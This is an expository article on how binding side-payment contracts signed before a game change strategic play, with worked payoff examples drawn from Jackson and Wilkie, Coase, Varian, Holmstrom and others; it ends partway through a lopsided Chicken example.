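# Contracts Signed Before a Game: How Conditional Payments Shape Later Strategic Play

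## The two stages: first a contract, then the game

In game theory, a game is any situation in which several parties each choose an action and each party's payoff depends on what all of them choose. Analysts usually treat the players, actions and payoffs as fixed, but people who foresee a problem often change the game before playing it. For example, a large donor to a public radio station promises to match whatever other listeners give in the next hour, or governments that share a fishery attach side payments to their treaty. Everyone can still act as they like, but some actions are now worth more and others less.

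A contract of this kind is a binding rule, fixed before play, that moves payoff from one player to another depending on what the players then do, without creating any new payoff. In the contract stage, the players propose, promise, accept or refuse payments. A transfer is a single payment from one player to another. The base game is the game the players play next, with its original payoffs.

### A game that goes wrong

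*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) begins its analysis with an example of a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it. Two people can each contribute one unit or nothing. The first unit is worth 4 to each person, a second is worth another 3 to each, and a unit costs its contributor 5. If only one person contributes, that person gets 4 − 5 = −1 and the other gets 4. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If neither does, both get 0. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

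| | Column contributes | Column withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Row withholds** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the column player contributes, the row player gets 4 by withholding and 2 by contributing. If the column player withholds, the row player gets 0 by withholding and −1 by contributing. Withholding is better in both cases, so it is a dominant action for the row player. The game is symmetric, so withholding is also dominant for the column player, and both players withhold and get 0.

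That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Joint contribution is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 4 by withholding. Game theorists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma. It is the best-known kind of social dilemma, in which individual incentives lead to an outcome worse for all than one they could reach together.

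Moving from 0, 0 to 2, 2 is a Pareto improvement, since it makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Moving to joint contribution from the corner where the row player contributes alone would raise the row player's payoff by 3 but reduce the column player's from 4 to 2. Both would still come out ahead if the row player gave the column player something between 2 and 3. This assumes transferable utility, meaning that a unit of payoff given up by one player is worth one unit to the recipient. The efficient outcome is then the one with the largest total payoff. Joint contribution is efficient because its total is 4, compared with 3 when only one player contributes and 0 when neither does.

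However, the total includes only the players' payoffs. When Jackson and Wilkie apply this definition to two competing firms, the "efficient" outcome is for the firms to collude and share a monopoly profit, and they note that customers are better off if the collusion fails.

### Adding a payment of 2.5

The two players now sign a contract before they play. It requires a player who withholds while the other contributes to pay the contributor 2.5. Payoffs stay the same when both contribute or both withhold. When only one player contributes, the contributor gets −1 + 2.5 = 1.5 and the other player gets 4 − 2.5 = 1.5.

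| | Column contributes | Column withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Row withholds** | 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 0 |

If the other player contributes, a player now gets 2 by contributing and 1.5 by withholding. If the other player withholds, contributing brings 1.5 and withholding brings 0. Contributing is now the dominant strategy, so both players contribute and nobody pays the 2.5.

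Any payment above 2 would work, because a player gains 2 by withholding from a contributor. If the payment were 1.5, a player facing a contributor would still earn 2.5 by withholding, compared with 2 by contributing. A player facing someone who withholds would earn 0.5 by contributing, compared with 0 by withholding. Each player would then want to do the opposite of the other, and the game would have two equilibria in which only one player contributes.

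Jackson and Wilkie's notation covers the general case. Write $v_i(x)$ for what player $i$ gets in the base game when the players take the combination of actions $x$, and $t_{ij}(x)$ for the transfer that $i$ then owes to $j$. Player $i$'s payoff under the contract is

$$U_i(x,t) = v_i(x) + \sum_{j \neq i} \bigl(t_{ji}(x) - t_{ij}(x)\bigr)$$

or, in words, the base payoff plus everything coming in minus everything going out. Each transfer enters once as a gain and once as a loss, so the total never changes. The lopsided outcomes add up to 3 with the contract and without it. The contract helps only because it steers the players away from them.

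Whether the players sign depends on what they expect to follow. If both sign, each expects a payoff of 2. If either refuses, they play the base game and each gets 0, which is their disagreement payoff, the amount a player expects without a contract. Both therefore prefer having the contract. But if they decide separately and each expects the other to refuse, neither gains by signing, so mutual refusal is also an equilibrium. This equilibrium is fragile because signing never leaves a player worse off here and may leave them better off.

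Working backwards from the game to the contract in this way leads to a stricter notion of equilibrium. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a plan for the whole sequence that is an equilibrium from every point on, including points the players never reach, so it contains no empty threats. Suppose the row player can offer either the plain contract or a version that also pays the column player a fee of 1 for signing, whatever happens afterwards. The column player announces that they will refuse the plain version. A row player who believes this should offer the fee, which leaves them with 2 − 1 = 1 instead of the 0 that follows a refusal. These two plans form a Nash equilibrium, because the row player never tests the announcement. But if the row player did offer the plain contract, the column player would get 2 by signing and 0 by refusing, and so would sign. The threat is therefore empty, and subgame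 perfection rules out this equilibrium.

### Binding the payment and leaving the action free

A player who has signed the 2.5 contract may still withhold, but then owes money if the other player contributed. An agreement that bound both players to contribute would instead remove the option of withholding.

Jackson and Wilkie make this distinction by contrasting their model with one that Kalai and Samet published in 1985, in which players vote until they agree unanimously on a binding "social state". Kalai and Samet found that, given enough rounds of voting, the players reach a Pareto-efficient agreement, one that no further change could improve for some without hurting others. If the agreed state includes how a later game will go, however, the players must be able to bind themselves to their moves. Jackson and Wilkie's players can bind themselves only to payments. Their play afterwards must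 also be an equilibrium given those payments, which means that players who have agreed on a payment rule must still find it worthwhile, when the time comes, to do what the rule was meant to encourage.

The weaker commitment is easier to administer because someone only has to observe what the players did and move money accordingly, not control their behaviour. The two kinds of commitment also become more alike as the sums grow, because a player who promises to pay a ruinous amount if they withhold has, in practice, given up withholding. Jackson and Wilkie describe promises that depend on the promisor's own action as a way of posting a bond.

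### What a model of the contract stage has to settle

Different rules for the contract stage can lead to different predicted outcomes for the same base game. One such rule is who may make offers, and when. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, all players announce their promises simultaneously. In *Alternate contracts for side payments*, a later paper that responds to theirs, two players take turns making binding offers. In models where several principals, such as employers or lobby groups, compete to influence one agent, typically only the principals can offer payments.

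Conditional payments also differ in whether they require consent. A unilateral promise, such as a donor's matching pledge, is a binding offer of transfers that takes effect without the recipient's agreement. A signed contract takes effect only if every party accepts it. The 2.5 contract can be split into two unilateral promises, under which each player must pay the other 2.5 if that player withholds and the other contributes. Requiring signatures means that neither player is bound unless both are. Without that requirement, each player decides alone what to promise, and Jackson and Wilkie show that self-interested players in this game would not settle on those two promises. A recipient who dislikes a promise can still cancel it by promising the same amount back.

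Jackson and Wilkie let a transfer depend on the combination of all players' actions. The 2.5 payment requires this, since a player owes it only if they withhold and the other contributes. Earlier work on matching contributions, beginning with Guttman in 1978, allowed only payments proportional to what the other player gives, and it reached more optimistic conclusions. Jackson and Wilkie attribute the disagreement to that restriction. In their own model, players can promise rewards but cannot fine, tax or threaten one another, and no promise can depend on another player's promise. This last rule prevents two contracts from referring to each other in a way that leaves neither with a definite meaning.

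Finally, something has to enforce the payments. Jackson and Wilkie list reputation, a deposit held by a third party and the courts, and assume that one of them works and that the enforcer can see what the players did.

### Coase's claim and the missing procedure

The best-known source of the expectation that people will bargain their way out of a bad outcome is *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960). In its example, a cattle-raiser's animals trample a neighbouring farmer's crop, which sells at $1 a ton. Two steers destroy 3 tons a year and three destroy 6, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, adding that steer costs him $3 in compensation. If it does not, the farmer will pay him up to $3 to keep the herd at two, and he gives up that $3 if he adds the third. The third steer costs him the same under both rules, so he keeps the same number of animals.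 Coase concluded that, once the law has settled who holds which rights, and provided the pricing system works without cost, the parties will reach the arrangement that maximises the value of production, whichever of them the law favours.

Coase did not think it realistic to assume that deals cost nothing to make. He wrote that finding the other party, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that people keep to it are often expensive enough to prevent deals that would otherwise go ahead. Most of his article is about those costs. Later economists focused instead on his result for the case without them, which George Stigler named the "Coase theorem" in a 1966 textbook.

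Scholars still disagree about exactly what the Coase theorem asserts. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, counts dozens of versions, many of them inconsistent with one another, and finds no generally accepted formal proof. He distinguishes Coase's claim that the outcome is efficient from his claim that it is the same whoever starts with the rights. Many later versions drop the second claim, because owning a right makes a person richer and can change what they want or what they would accept to give it up. The assumption of transferable utility can also fail. In research on divorce that Medema reviews, a spouse who wants to leave may have no way to compensate the other for lost time with their children, so whether the law requires both to consent can matter a good deal.

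The larger dispute is over what "without cost" covers. If it means only the time and paperwork of making a deal, the theorem is false, since people can still bluff, hold out or hide what they know. If it excludes anything that could prevent an efficient deal, critics reply that the theorem is true by definition. Medema prefers a broad reading under which information is free and everyone knows everything about everyone else. He argues that rational people will then reach an efficient outcome because full information leaves no room for strategic manipulation, and he cites Jackson and Wilkie's article as part of his support. But the published version, *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005), seems to contradict him. It reports that outcomes are not always efficient "despite complete information and costless contracting", because players who know each other's payoffs still manipulate one another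 through the payments they offer.

The two accounts can differ this much because Coase never described how his farmer and cattle-raiser reach their bargain. In one variant of the example, he leaves the size of the payment to "the shrewdness of the farmer and the cattle-raiser as bargainers". He also concedes that the cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd just to extract a bigger payment, but treats this as a preliminary that does not affect where the two finally settle. According to Medema, game theorists later objected that the theorem's defenders had not specified the rules of the bargaining or what would count as a solution. One way to fill this gap is cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve through binding agreements. The theorem holds there for two parties, but only because the method assumes that they will reach an efficient agreement.

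The alternative is to treat the contract stage as a game too, with players who want the best deal for themselves. Coase's claim then splits into two questions. Which outcomes can a contract support, given that everyone will act in their own interest after signing it? And which of the possible contracts will the players choose?

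## Which outcomes conditional payments can support

Suppose the players have already agreed, by whatever means, on the outcome they want from the base game. They must now write transfers that make it in each player's own interest to choose the action this outcome requires.

### A large enough penalty

An action profile is a list of one action for each player, such as "both contribute". For any profile $a$ in a game with $n$ players, a contract can require each player $i$ who does anything other than $a_i$ to pay a sum $F_i$, split equally among the other $n-1$ players.

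To see what the contract does, compare player $i$'s payoff from complying with the payoff from some other action $x_i$, while everyone else plays $x_{-i}$. Some of the others may have departed too, in which case $i$ receives part of their penalties. Those receipts depend only on what the others did, so they drop out of the comparison. What remains is $v_i(a_i, x_{-i})$ for complying and $v_i(x_i, x_{-i}) - F_i$ for departing. Complying is better whatever the others do if

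$$F_i > \max_{x_i,\,x_{-i}} \bigl[v_i(x_i, x_{-i}) - v_i(a_i, x_{-i})\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the most that player $i$ could gain in the base game by departing from $a_i$. Once the penalty exceeds this gain, $a_i$ is a dominant action. Everyone complies, so nobody owes anything and the players receive their base-game payoffs from the profile $a$.

For the contribution game in the previous section, the formula gives the same threshold of 2 found there. Someone who knows the payoffs only roughly can set a larger payment than necessary. A sum larger than the gap between a player's best and worst payoffs, here 4 − (−1) = 5, is always enough, and nobody has to pay it unless a player departs from the agreed play by mistake.

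A smaller penalty may be enough if each player already expects the others to comply. The penalty then only has to cover player $i$'s temptation at $a$, which is what $i$ gains by departing from it alone. This makes $a$ a Nash equilibrium but may leave other equilibria in place.

The derivation also works when $a$ is a bad outcome, such as the profile in which the row player contributes alone and ends up with −1. The players can also add a fixed payment that one owes the other whatever happens, which shifts payoff between them without affecting anyone's choice of action. So if actions are visible and payments unlimited, a contract can support any action profile, with any division of its total payoff.

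The need for consent narrows the range of outcomes contracts can support, because a player will not sign a contract that leaves them below their disagreement payoff. In *CoopEval*, a benchmark of methods for getting language-model agents to cooperate, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyze a contract stage with proposals and votes. They prove that if a profile gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the base game does, its payoffs can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the two stages together. Mutual refusal remains an equilibrium in the benchmark's social dilemmas, as it did with the 2.5 contract.

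### Promises from an outsider

The money for the incentives can come from someone outside the game. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) considers an outsider who cares how a game turns out but cannot change its rules, forbid an action or collect a fine. The outsider can only promise the players money, and the players trust the promise.

In their example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast provider gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, its speed halves, so each gets 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. The outsider wants them to use different providers, so it promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1's payoff comes first in the table.

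| | Agent 2 fast | Agent 2 slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 fast** | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1 slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

Fast is now dominant for agent 1, who gets 13 instead of 4 or 6 instead of 2, depending on agent 2's choice. Slow is dominant for agent 2, who gets 4 instead of 3 or 12 instead of 6, depending on agent 1's choice. Agent 1 therefore chooses fast and agent 2 chooses slow, and the outsider pays nothing because both promises apply only to outcomes that do not occur. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that the agents avoid dominated actions.

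The intervention is free because this way of separating was already a Nash equilibrium of the base game. For a general profile $z$, Monderer and Tennenholtz show that the outsider's price is

$$k(z) = \sum_{i} \max_{x_i} \bigl[v_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - v_i(z)\bigr]$$

which is the sum of the players' temptations at $z$. An outsider who cannot punish departures has to make compliance as attractive as the best departure, and therefore has to pay the players when they comply. The price is zero exactly when $z$ is a Nash equilibrium. For joint contribution in the contribution game it is 2 + 2 = 4. The two players can get the same behaviour for nothing by writing their own contract, because that contract can take money from whoever withholds.

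Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that finding the cheapest set of promises is NP-hard when the outsider would be content with any of several outcomes. This means that no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

### Paying when everyone complies

A penalty can make a player comply and still leave them worse off than if they had never signed. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give a game in which this matters:

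| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Row B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Action A is dominant for the column player, so without a contract both play A and get 0. The efficient outcome is for both to play B, which has a total payoff of 7. A penalty slightly above 1 would keep the column player from switching to A there, since switching only raises its payoff from −3 to −2. But the column player would refuse to sign that contract, because it would get −3 instead of 0. To get the column player to sign, the row player must pay it more than 3 when both play B. In Geffner and colleagues' version the payment is 6, which leaves the row player with 4 and the column player with 3.

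So the players need a payment that is actually made whenever the chosen profile would otherwise leave somebody below their disagreement payoff. Such a payment can give the person making it a new reason to deviate. In a game that Jackson and Wilkie analyse, the efficient outcome is top-left, which gives each player 4. The column player can get 6 by playing right, whatever the row player does, so will play left only if paid at least 2. That payment leaves the row player with 2 at top-left. Bottom-left would give the row player 5, so the row player must also owe at least 3 there. The players choose top-left, so only the payment of 2 is made.

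Payments made on compliance can also take a player beyond anything in the base game. Tewolde and colleagues show this in a footnote with a one-sided case:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Player 1 chooses the row and always prefers bottom, where player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 0. Player 2 could get 10 in the top row. If player 2 commits to pay 5 when player 1 plays top, player 1 gets 5 from top and still gets 1 from bottom, so player 1 plays top. Player 2 then plays left and gets 10 − 5 = 5, since right would give −5.

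Both players gain, and player 1 receives 5, although no outcome of the game itself paid player 1 more than 1. Any payment between 1 and 10 would have left both better off. Repeating the game without transfers could not have produced this result, because a player's average payoff over many rounds cannot exceed their best payoff in a single round.

### Matching offers and compensation

The writer of a penalty contract must know which profile to aim for. Older schemes instead attach a price or subsidy to each action and let the players find the right amounts. Guttman (1978), in *Understanding Collective Action*, proposed the first of these for public goods. His model predicts an efficient level of provision without coercion if the contributors are identical and perfectly informed.

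The steps are easiest to follow in Guttman (1982), in *A Non-Cournot Model of Voluntary Collective Action*, which generalises the earlier model. First, each person $i$ announces a matching rate $b_i$, a promise to add $b_i$ for every unit that somebody else gives. Then each person chooses a flat contribution $a_i$. The total amount of the public good is

$$X = \sum_i a_i \Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \neq i} b_j\Bigr)$$

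Each unit that person $i$ gives therefore buys more than one unit of the good, so the effective price of a unit falls to 1 divided by the expression in brackets.

Suppose two neighbours are paying for a shared garden. The first dollar spent is worth $1.20 to each of them, and the value of each further dollar falls by one cent. A neighbour paying full price stops contributing when the total reaches $20, because another dollar is then worth only $1 to them. The efficient total is $70, where another dollar is worth 50 cents to each neighbour, or $1 to both together. If each matches the other's flat contributions dollar for dollar, a dollar's worth of garden costs the giver 50 cents. Each neighbour then wants the total to reach $70, and flat contributions totalling $35 are enough because matching adds the other $35.

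Guttman finds that self-interested people will choose a matching rate of one when there are no income effects, meaning that a person's demand for the good does not depend on how rich they are. With positive income effects, people gain less from matching and provide less of the good. He restricts offers to fixed rates partly to keep the mathematics manageable and partly because he doubts that real people compare every form an offer could take. He argues that people would honour a matching offer after the other person has given because they will deal with one another again, though he does not model this.

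In the contribution game, each player likewise offers to pay the other 2 for contributing. The payments cancel when both contribute. Jackson and Wilkie show that these offers make contributing weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than withholding and sometimes better. They credit the insight to Guttman, and its extension to other games with externalities (costs or benefits that one player's action imposes on another) to Danziger and Schnytzer and to Varian. The offers are no longer stable once players can promise other kinds of payments, as the next section explains.

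*A Solution to the Problem of Externalities when Agents are Well-Informed* (Varian, 1994) presents a compensation mechanism for a regulator who does not know how large an externality is when the parties do. For example, suppose a factory sells its product for 10 a unit. Making $x$ units costs it $x^2/2$ and does another $x^2/2$ of damage to a fishery downstream. Without intervention, the factory makes 10 units and earns 50, while the fishery loses 50, so the total is 0. The efficient output is 5 units, where the price equals the cost of one more unit plus the damage it does. The total is then 25.

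In the announcement stage, each firm names a charge per unit of output. The factory pays the charge the fishery names, and the fishery receives compensation at the rate the factory names. The factory also pays a penalty that grows with the gap between the two figures. In the choice stage, the factory decides how much to produce.

The factory chooses its output last, and at a charge of $p$ it makes $10 - p$ units. Before that, the factory names the same figure as the fishery, because its own figure affects its profit only through the penalty. The fishery's figure affects its profit only through the factory's output. If the compensation for another unit exceeds the damage, the fishery wants more output and names a lower charge. If the compensation falls short, it names a higher one. The fishery therefore has a reason to change its figure unless the charge equals the damage from one more unit,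 which is $x$. Combining $p = x$ with $x = 10 - p$ gives a charge of 5 and an output of 5. The factory pays the fishery 25, and each ends up with 12.5.

Varian's result depends on each firm knowing the other's costs. If the two figures agree, the factory pays exactly what the fishery receives. If they differ, the regulator covers the shortfall or keeps the surplus, so with only two parties the payments between them do not always balance. A simpler version for the prisoner's dilemma has no regulator, and each player names a sum they will pay the other for cooperating.

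The scheme is efficient, but one side may still reject it. A factory with a legal right to pollute would refuse because its profit would drop from 50 to 12.5. The fishery gains 62.5, however, so a fixed payment from the fishery to the factory of between 37.5 and 62.5 would leave both better off.

### When only the total is visible

The penalty contract works because someone can tell who deviated. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied teams whose members see only their joint output. Border (2004), in lecture notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, completes the proof and states that if pay can depend only on total output, and the members must share all of that output, no sharing rule makes the efficient effort levels an equilibrium.

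Suppose two partners produce a joint output. Each unit of effort adds 4 to it, and an effort of $e$ costs the partner who makes it $e^2/2$. The efficient effort is 4 each, which produces 32 at a cost of 8 to each partner. If one partner cuts back from 4 to 2, that partner's cost falls from 8 to 2, a saving of 6, and output falls from 32 to 24. Deterring the cut requires paying that partner at least 6 less when output is 24 than when it is 32.

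But nobody can tell which partner cut back, so the rule must reduce each partner's pay by 6, or 12 in all. Output has fallen by only 8, and the partners have to share everything that is left, so at least one of them gains by slacking, however they divide the output. If they split it equally, each chooses an effort of 2 and ends up with 6, compared with 8 if both had made the efficient effort.

Border's argument applies this reasoning to very small cuts in effort and any number of members. At the efficient point, a member's last bit of effort costs them exactly what it adds to output. To deter all $n$ members from cutting effort, total pay would have to fall by about $n$ times the lost output, but under full sharing it can fall only by the lost output. The proof covers rules under which pay jumps at some level of output and rules that fine members.

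Contracts fail in the contribution game for the same reason if the players can see only the total number of units given. The contract would have to leave both players at least 2 worse off when the total is one than when it is two. But a payment between two people always makes one of them better off, so no such contract exists.

The problem goes away if the team may give up money. Border describes a rule that pays each member a fixed sum if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. In the example, each partner could get 16 at an output of 32 and nothing below it. A partner who slacked would get nothing, so neither slacks. The difficulty comes if output falls short, because the partners then have up to 31 units that they have agreed not to take.

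Holmstrom's solution is to have a principal from outside the team run a pay scheme in which payments need not add up to what the team produces. He suggests that this gives firms that partly separate ownership from labour an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among the workers. In the terms used here, the principal becomes another party to the contract and receives what the team forfeits.

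Even an outsider who sees every agent's final choice cannot tell whether the agents chose at random. This matters in Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, where a fairer outcome would have both agents choose a provider at random, with suitable odds. Monderer and Tennenholtz note that the problem disappears if the agents are programs whose code the outsider can read. The question of which departures a contract can detect comes up again with learning agents, whose games unfold over many steps.

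### Limits on what players can pay

The penalty contract also assumes that players can afford the penalty. Suppose player $i$ can pay at most $c_i$. To keep $i$ from departing, the contract can take $c_i$ away on departure and, if that is not enough, have the others reward $i$ for complying. Those rewards have to come from the other players, so across the group they add up to zero. Adding up everyone's conditions shows that a profile can be a Nash equilibrium under some contract only if

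$$\sum_i c_i \;\geq\; \sum_i \max_{x_i} \bigl[v_i(x_i, a_{-i}) - v_i(a)\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is again the sum of the temptations, which is what Monderer and Tennenholtz's outsider would have to spend. The players must be able to put this amount at risk, but they do not have to spend it.

In the contribution game, a contract can support joint contribution only if the players' payment limits add up to at least 4. If each player can pay only 1.5, no contract works. If the row player can pay 1.5 and the column player 2.5, a contract works, but the column player has to pay the row player 0.5 when both contribute. The row player, who has the lower limit, then gets 2.5, and the column player gets 1.5. Neither gains by withholding, because the row player would get 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 and the column player would get 4 − 2.5 = 1.5.

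All of these calculations assume transferable utility. Tewolde and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails, for instance when a person is emotionally attached to an item that means little to anyone else. Jackson and Wilkie likewise leave open what happens when goods are worth different amounts to different players. When the assumption fails, the problem lies with payments that players actually make. A penalty that nobody ends up paying only has to hurt the person who would pay it, so it works even if the recipient would value it little.

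In Geffner and colleagues' game, the efficient outcome gives the row player 10, but the column player needs more than 3 units of value to accept it. If only a third of what the row player gives up reaches the column player, the row player must give up more than 9 and keeps less than 1. If a quarter reaches the column player, the row player would have to give up more than 12, which exceeds the 10 it receives, so no deal is possible.

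## When each player can promise payments alone

A penalty contract works once the players have agreed on the outcome they want. Jackson and Wilkie ask what happens when each player decides alone what to promise, without any agreement.

In the model, all players publicly announce their promises at the same time, then play the base game. Promised amounts cannot be negative, so players can give away their own money but cannot take anyone else's. With two players, only the difference between their promises affects either payoff, so each can cancel some or all of the other's promise by promising money back.

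Jackson and Wilkie call an outcome supportable if it can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium where the players do not choose their promises at random. An outcome here is a combination of actions and each player's payoff after payments.

They also point out an advantage of allowing only gifts. Once the game is over, a promised payment just moves money between players, so they will not agree to change it because any change would hurt one of them. Carrying out a threat of violence usually hurts the person who made it as well, so both sides may prefer to drop the threat afterwards.

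### How the promises of 2 come apart

In the contribution game, both players get 2 if both contribute and 0 if both withhold. A lone contributor gets −1 and the other player gets 4. A promise to pay the other player 2 for contributing just covers what that player could gain by withholding, so neither has a reason to promise more. If each promises the other 2, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Column contributes | Column withholds |
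|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| **Row withholds** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Joint contribution is now an equilibrium, but the row player can do better by making a different promise. Suppose the column player still promises 2, while the row player promises to pay the column player $1 + \varepsilon$ for every contribution either player makes, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number such as 0.1.

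| | Column contributes | Column withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | $2 - 2\varepsilon,\ 2 + 2\varepsilon$ | $-\varepsilon,\ 3 + \varepsilon$ |
| **Row withholds** | $3 - \varepsilon,\ \varepsilon$ | 0, 0 |

The row player now withholds no matter what the column player does. The column player then gets $\varepsilon$ by contributing and 0 by withholding, so the column player contributes. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the row player gets 2.9 and the column player gets 0.1. The total payoff has dropped from 4 to 3, but the row player has gained 0.9.

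The row player promises to pay the column player for the row player's own contribution, so that the column player can be sure the row player will withhold. This payment would return more than half of the 2 that the column player offered for the contribution, leaving too little to make contributing worthwhile. A smaller payment is then enough to get the column player to contribute, because contributing lowers their payoff by only 1 (from 0 to −1) when the row player withholds, compared with 2 when the row player contributes.

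The row player's offer is hardly more complicated than the one it replaces. Jackson and Wilkie observe that donors in fundraising drives often promise to match any contributions, not just other people's. They prove that every equilibrium of this two-stage game is inefficient, and that the players choose their promises at random.

### What a player can secure alone

To find out which outcomes can last, Jackson and Wilkie imagine that only one player may make promises. That player's solo payoff is the most they could then secure. If a promise leaves the base game with several equilibria, the calculation assumes that the players end up in the one that is worst for the player who made it. In symbols,

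$$u_i^s = \sup_{t_i} \ \min_{\mu \in NE(t_i)} EU_i(\mu, t_i)$$

Here $NE(t_i)$ is the set of Nash equilibria when only $i$'s promises are in force, $\mu$ is one of these equilibria, and $EU_i$ is $i$'s expected payoff, since players may randomise. The "sup" is the highest value that $i$ can reach or get arbitrarily close to.

In the contribution game, a row player who alone may promise can offer $1 + \varepsilon$ if the column player contributes.

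| | Column contributes | Column withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | $1 - \varepsilon,\ 3 + \varepsilon$ | −1, 4 |
| **Row withholds** | $3 - \varepsilon,\ \varepsilon$ | 0, 0 |

The row player withholds, the column player contributes, and the row player gets $3 - \varepsilon$. The row player can get as close to 3 as they like by shrinking $\varepsilon$.

The row player cannot get more than 3 with any promise. The column player can always get at least 0 by withholding, so when the column player contributes alone, the row player can take at most the total of 3. If the row player contributed too, the column player could get 4 by withholding and would demand at least 4 to contribute, leaving the row player nothing from the joint total of 4. The row player's solo payoff is therefore 3, and by symmetry so is the column player's. The two solo payoffs add up to 6, but the game never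 yields a total of more than 4.

### Cancelling a promise and adding another

Even when both players can make promises, neither gets less than their solo payoff in equilibrium. Suppose they have settled on some promises, and the row player expects less than their solo payoff. The row player can instead promise two payments at each outcome. The first returns whatever the column player promised to pay there, and the second is what the row player would have promised if they alone could make promises. The first payment cancels the column player's promise, so only the solo promise remains, and it brings the row player their solo payoff or something very close to it. The original promises were therefore not in equilibrium.

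In a two-player game, an outcome is therefore supportable only if each player gets at least their solo payoff. Two players cannot each get 3 from a total of 4, so no outcome of the contribution game is supportable.

Jackson and Wilkie prove that this condition is also sufficient for outcomes that were already Nash equilibria of the base game. The players can promise nothing and play the original equilibrium. If one of them makes a promise, both switch to whichever equilibrium of the changed game is worst for that player. That player then gets no more than their solo payoff, and the original equilibrium already gave them at least that much. An equilibrium of a two-player game therefore survives the introduction of promises exactly when it gives each player at least their solo payoff.

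Outcomes that depend on payments are harder to support, because the promised payments can give another player a reason to change the outcome. In the earlier game, the row player had to promise the column player 2 at top-left, to keep the column player from playing right, and 3 at bottom-left, to remove their own temptation to play bottom. Those promises support top-left, with 2 for the row player and 6 for the column player. Jackson and Wilkie then raise the column player's base payoff at bottom-left from 0 to 4. With the row player's promise of 3 added, the column player would get 7 there. Since the row player gets 2 from either row, the column player can promise them a tiny sum for playing bottom and collect almost 7 instead of 6.

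Jackson and Wilkie define a modified solo payoff. They find the smallest promises that could hold the outcome in place, keep the other player's share of those promises fixed, and calculate how much a player could secure by choosing their own promises freely. In a two-player game, an outcome is supportable exactly when each player gets at least this payoff.

Small changes in payoffs can decide the matter. Jackson and Wilkie give a second prisoner's dilemma, in which withholding is again dominant and joint contribution again efficient:

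| | Column contributes | Column withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row withholds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the solo payoffs are again 3 each, but joint contribution provides exactly that, and it is supportable.

For symmetric prisoner's dilemmas in which joint contribution is efficient, the condition depends only on whether withholding gains a player more against a contributor than against someone who also withholds. If it does, a player acting alone can do better than joint contribution by withholding and paying the other just enough to contribute anyway. In the original game the two gains are 2 and 1, so joint contribution fails. In the second game both are 1, so it holds.

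Jackson and Wilkie argue that having the players make their promises one after the other would make little difference, because a player who can still respond to the other's latest promise can cancel it and secure their solo payoff. *Alternate contracts for side payments* qualifies this, finding that alternating offers allow more efficient equilibria of a certain type than simultaneous offers do.

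### Promises that remove equilibria

Promises can help by removing a bad equilibrium. Suppose two players each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. Without promises, both choosing B is an equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. The row player can promise to pay the column player 2 if the row player chooses B and the column player chooses A. The column player then does better with A whatever the row player chooses, so both choose A and nobody pays. Each player's solo payoff is 2, so only the efficient equilibrium survives.

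Promises can also remove a good equilibrium. In another of Jackson and Wilkie's games, the efficient outcome is already an equilibrium without any contract.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

The row player prefers middle-centre, which pays them 3. They can commit to middle by promising the column player 4 whenever they choose top or bottom, since no payoff in the table is large enough to make that worth paying. The column player gets 0 from every column in the middle row, so a further promise of $\varepsilon$ for choosing centre is enough to make them choose it. The row player's solo payoff is therefore 3. The column player can do the same with bottom-right, so their solo payoff is also 3.

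The efficient equilibrium, which the players could have reached without the contract stage, gives each of them only 2, so it does not survive. The other two equilibria on the diagonal, which each give one player nothing, do not survive either. That leaves only equilibria in which the players choose their promises at random.

A promise of payment can also work as a threat, even though the model doesn't allow threats as such. Geffner and colleagues show this with a lopsided version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

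| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Row goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The base game has two equilibria in which exactly one driver swerves. The total payoff is 3 if the row player swerves and 2 if the column player does, so the first equilibrium is efficient. But the row player prefers the second, and can promise to pay the column player 20 if the row player swerves while the column player goes straight.

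| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | −19, 22 |
| **Row goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

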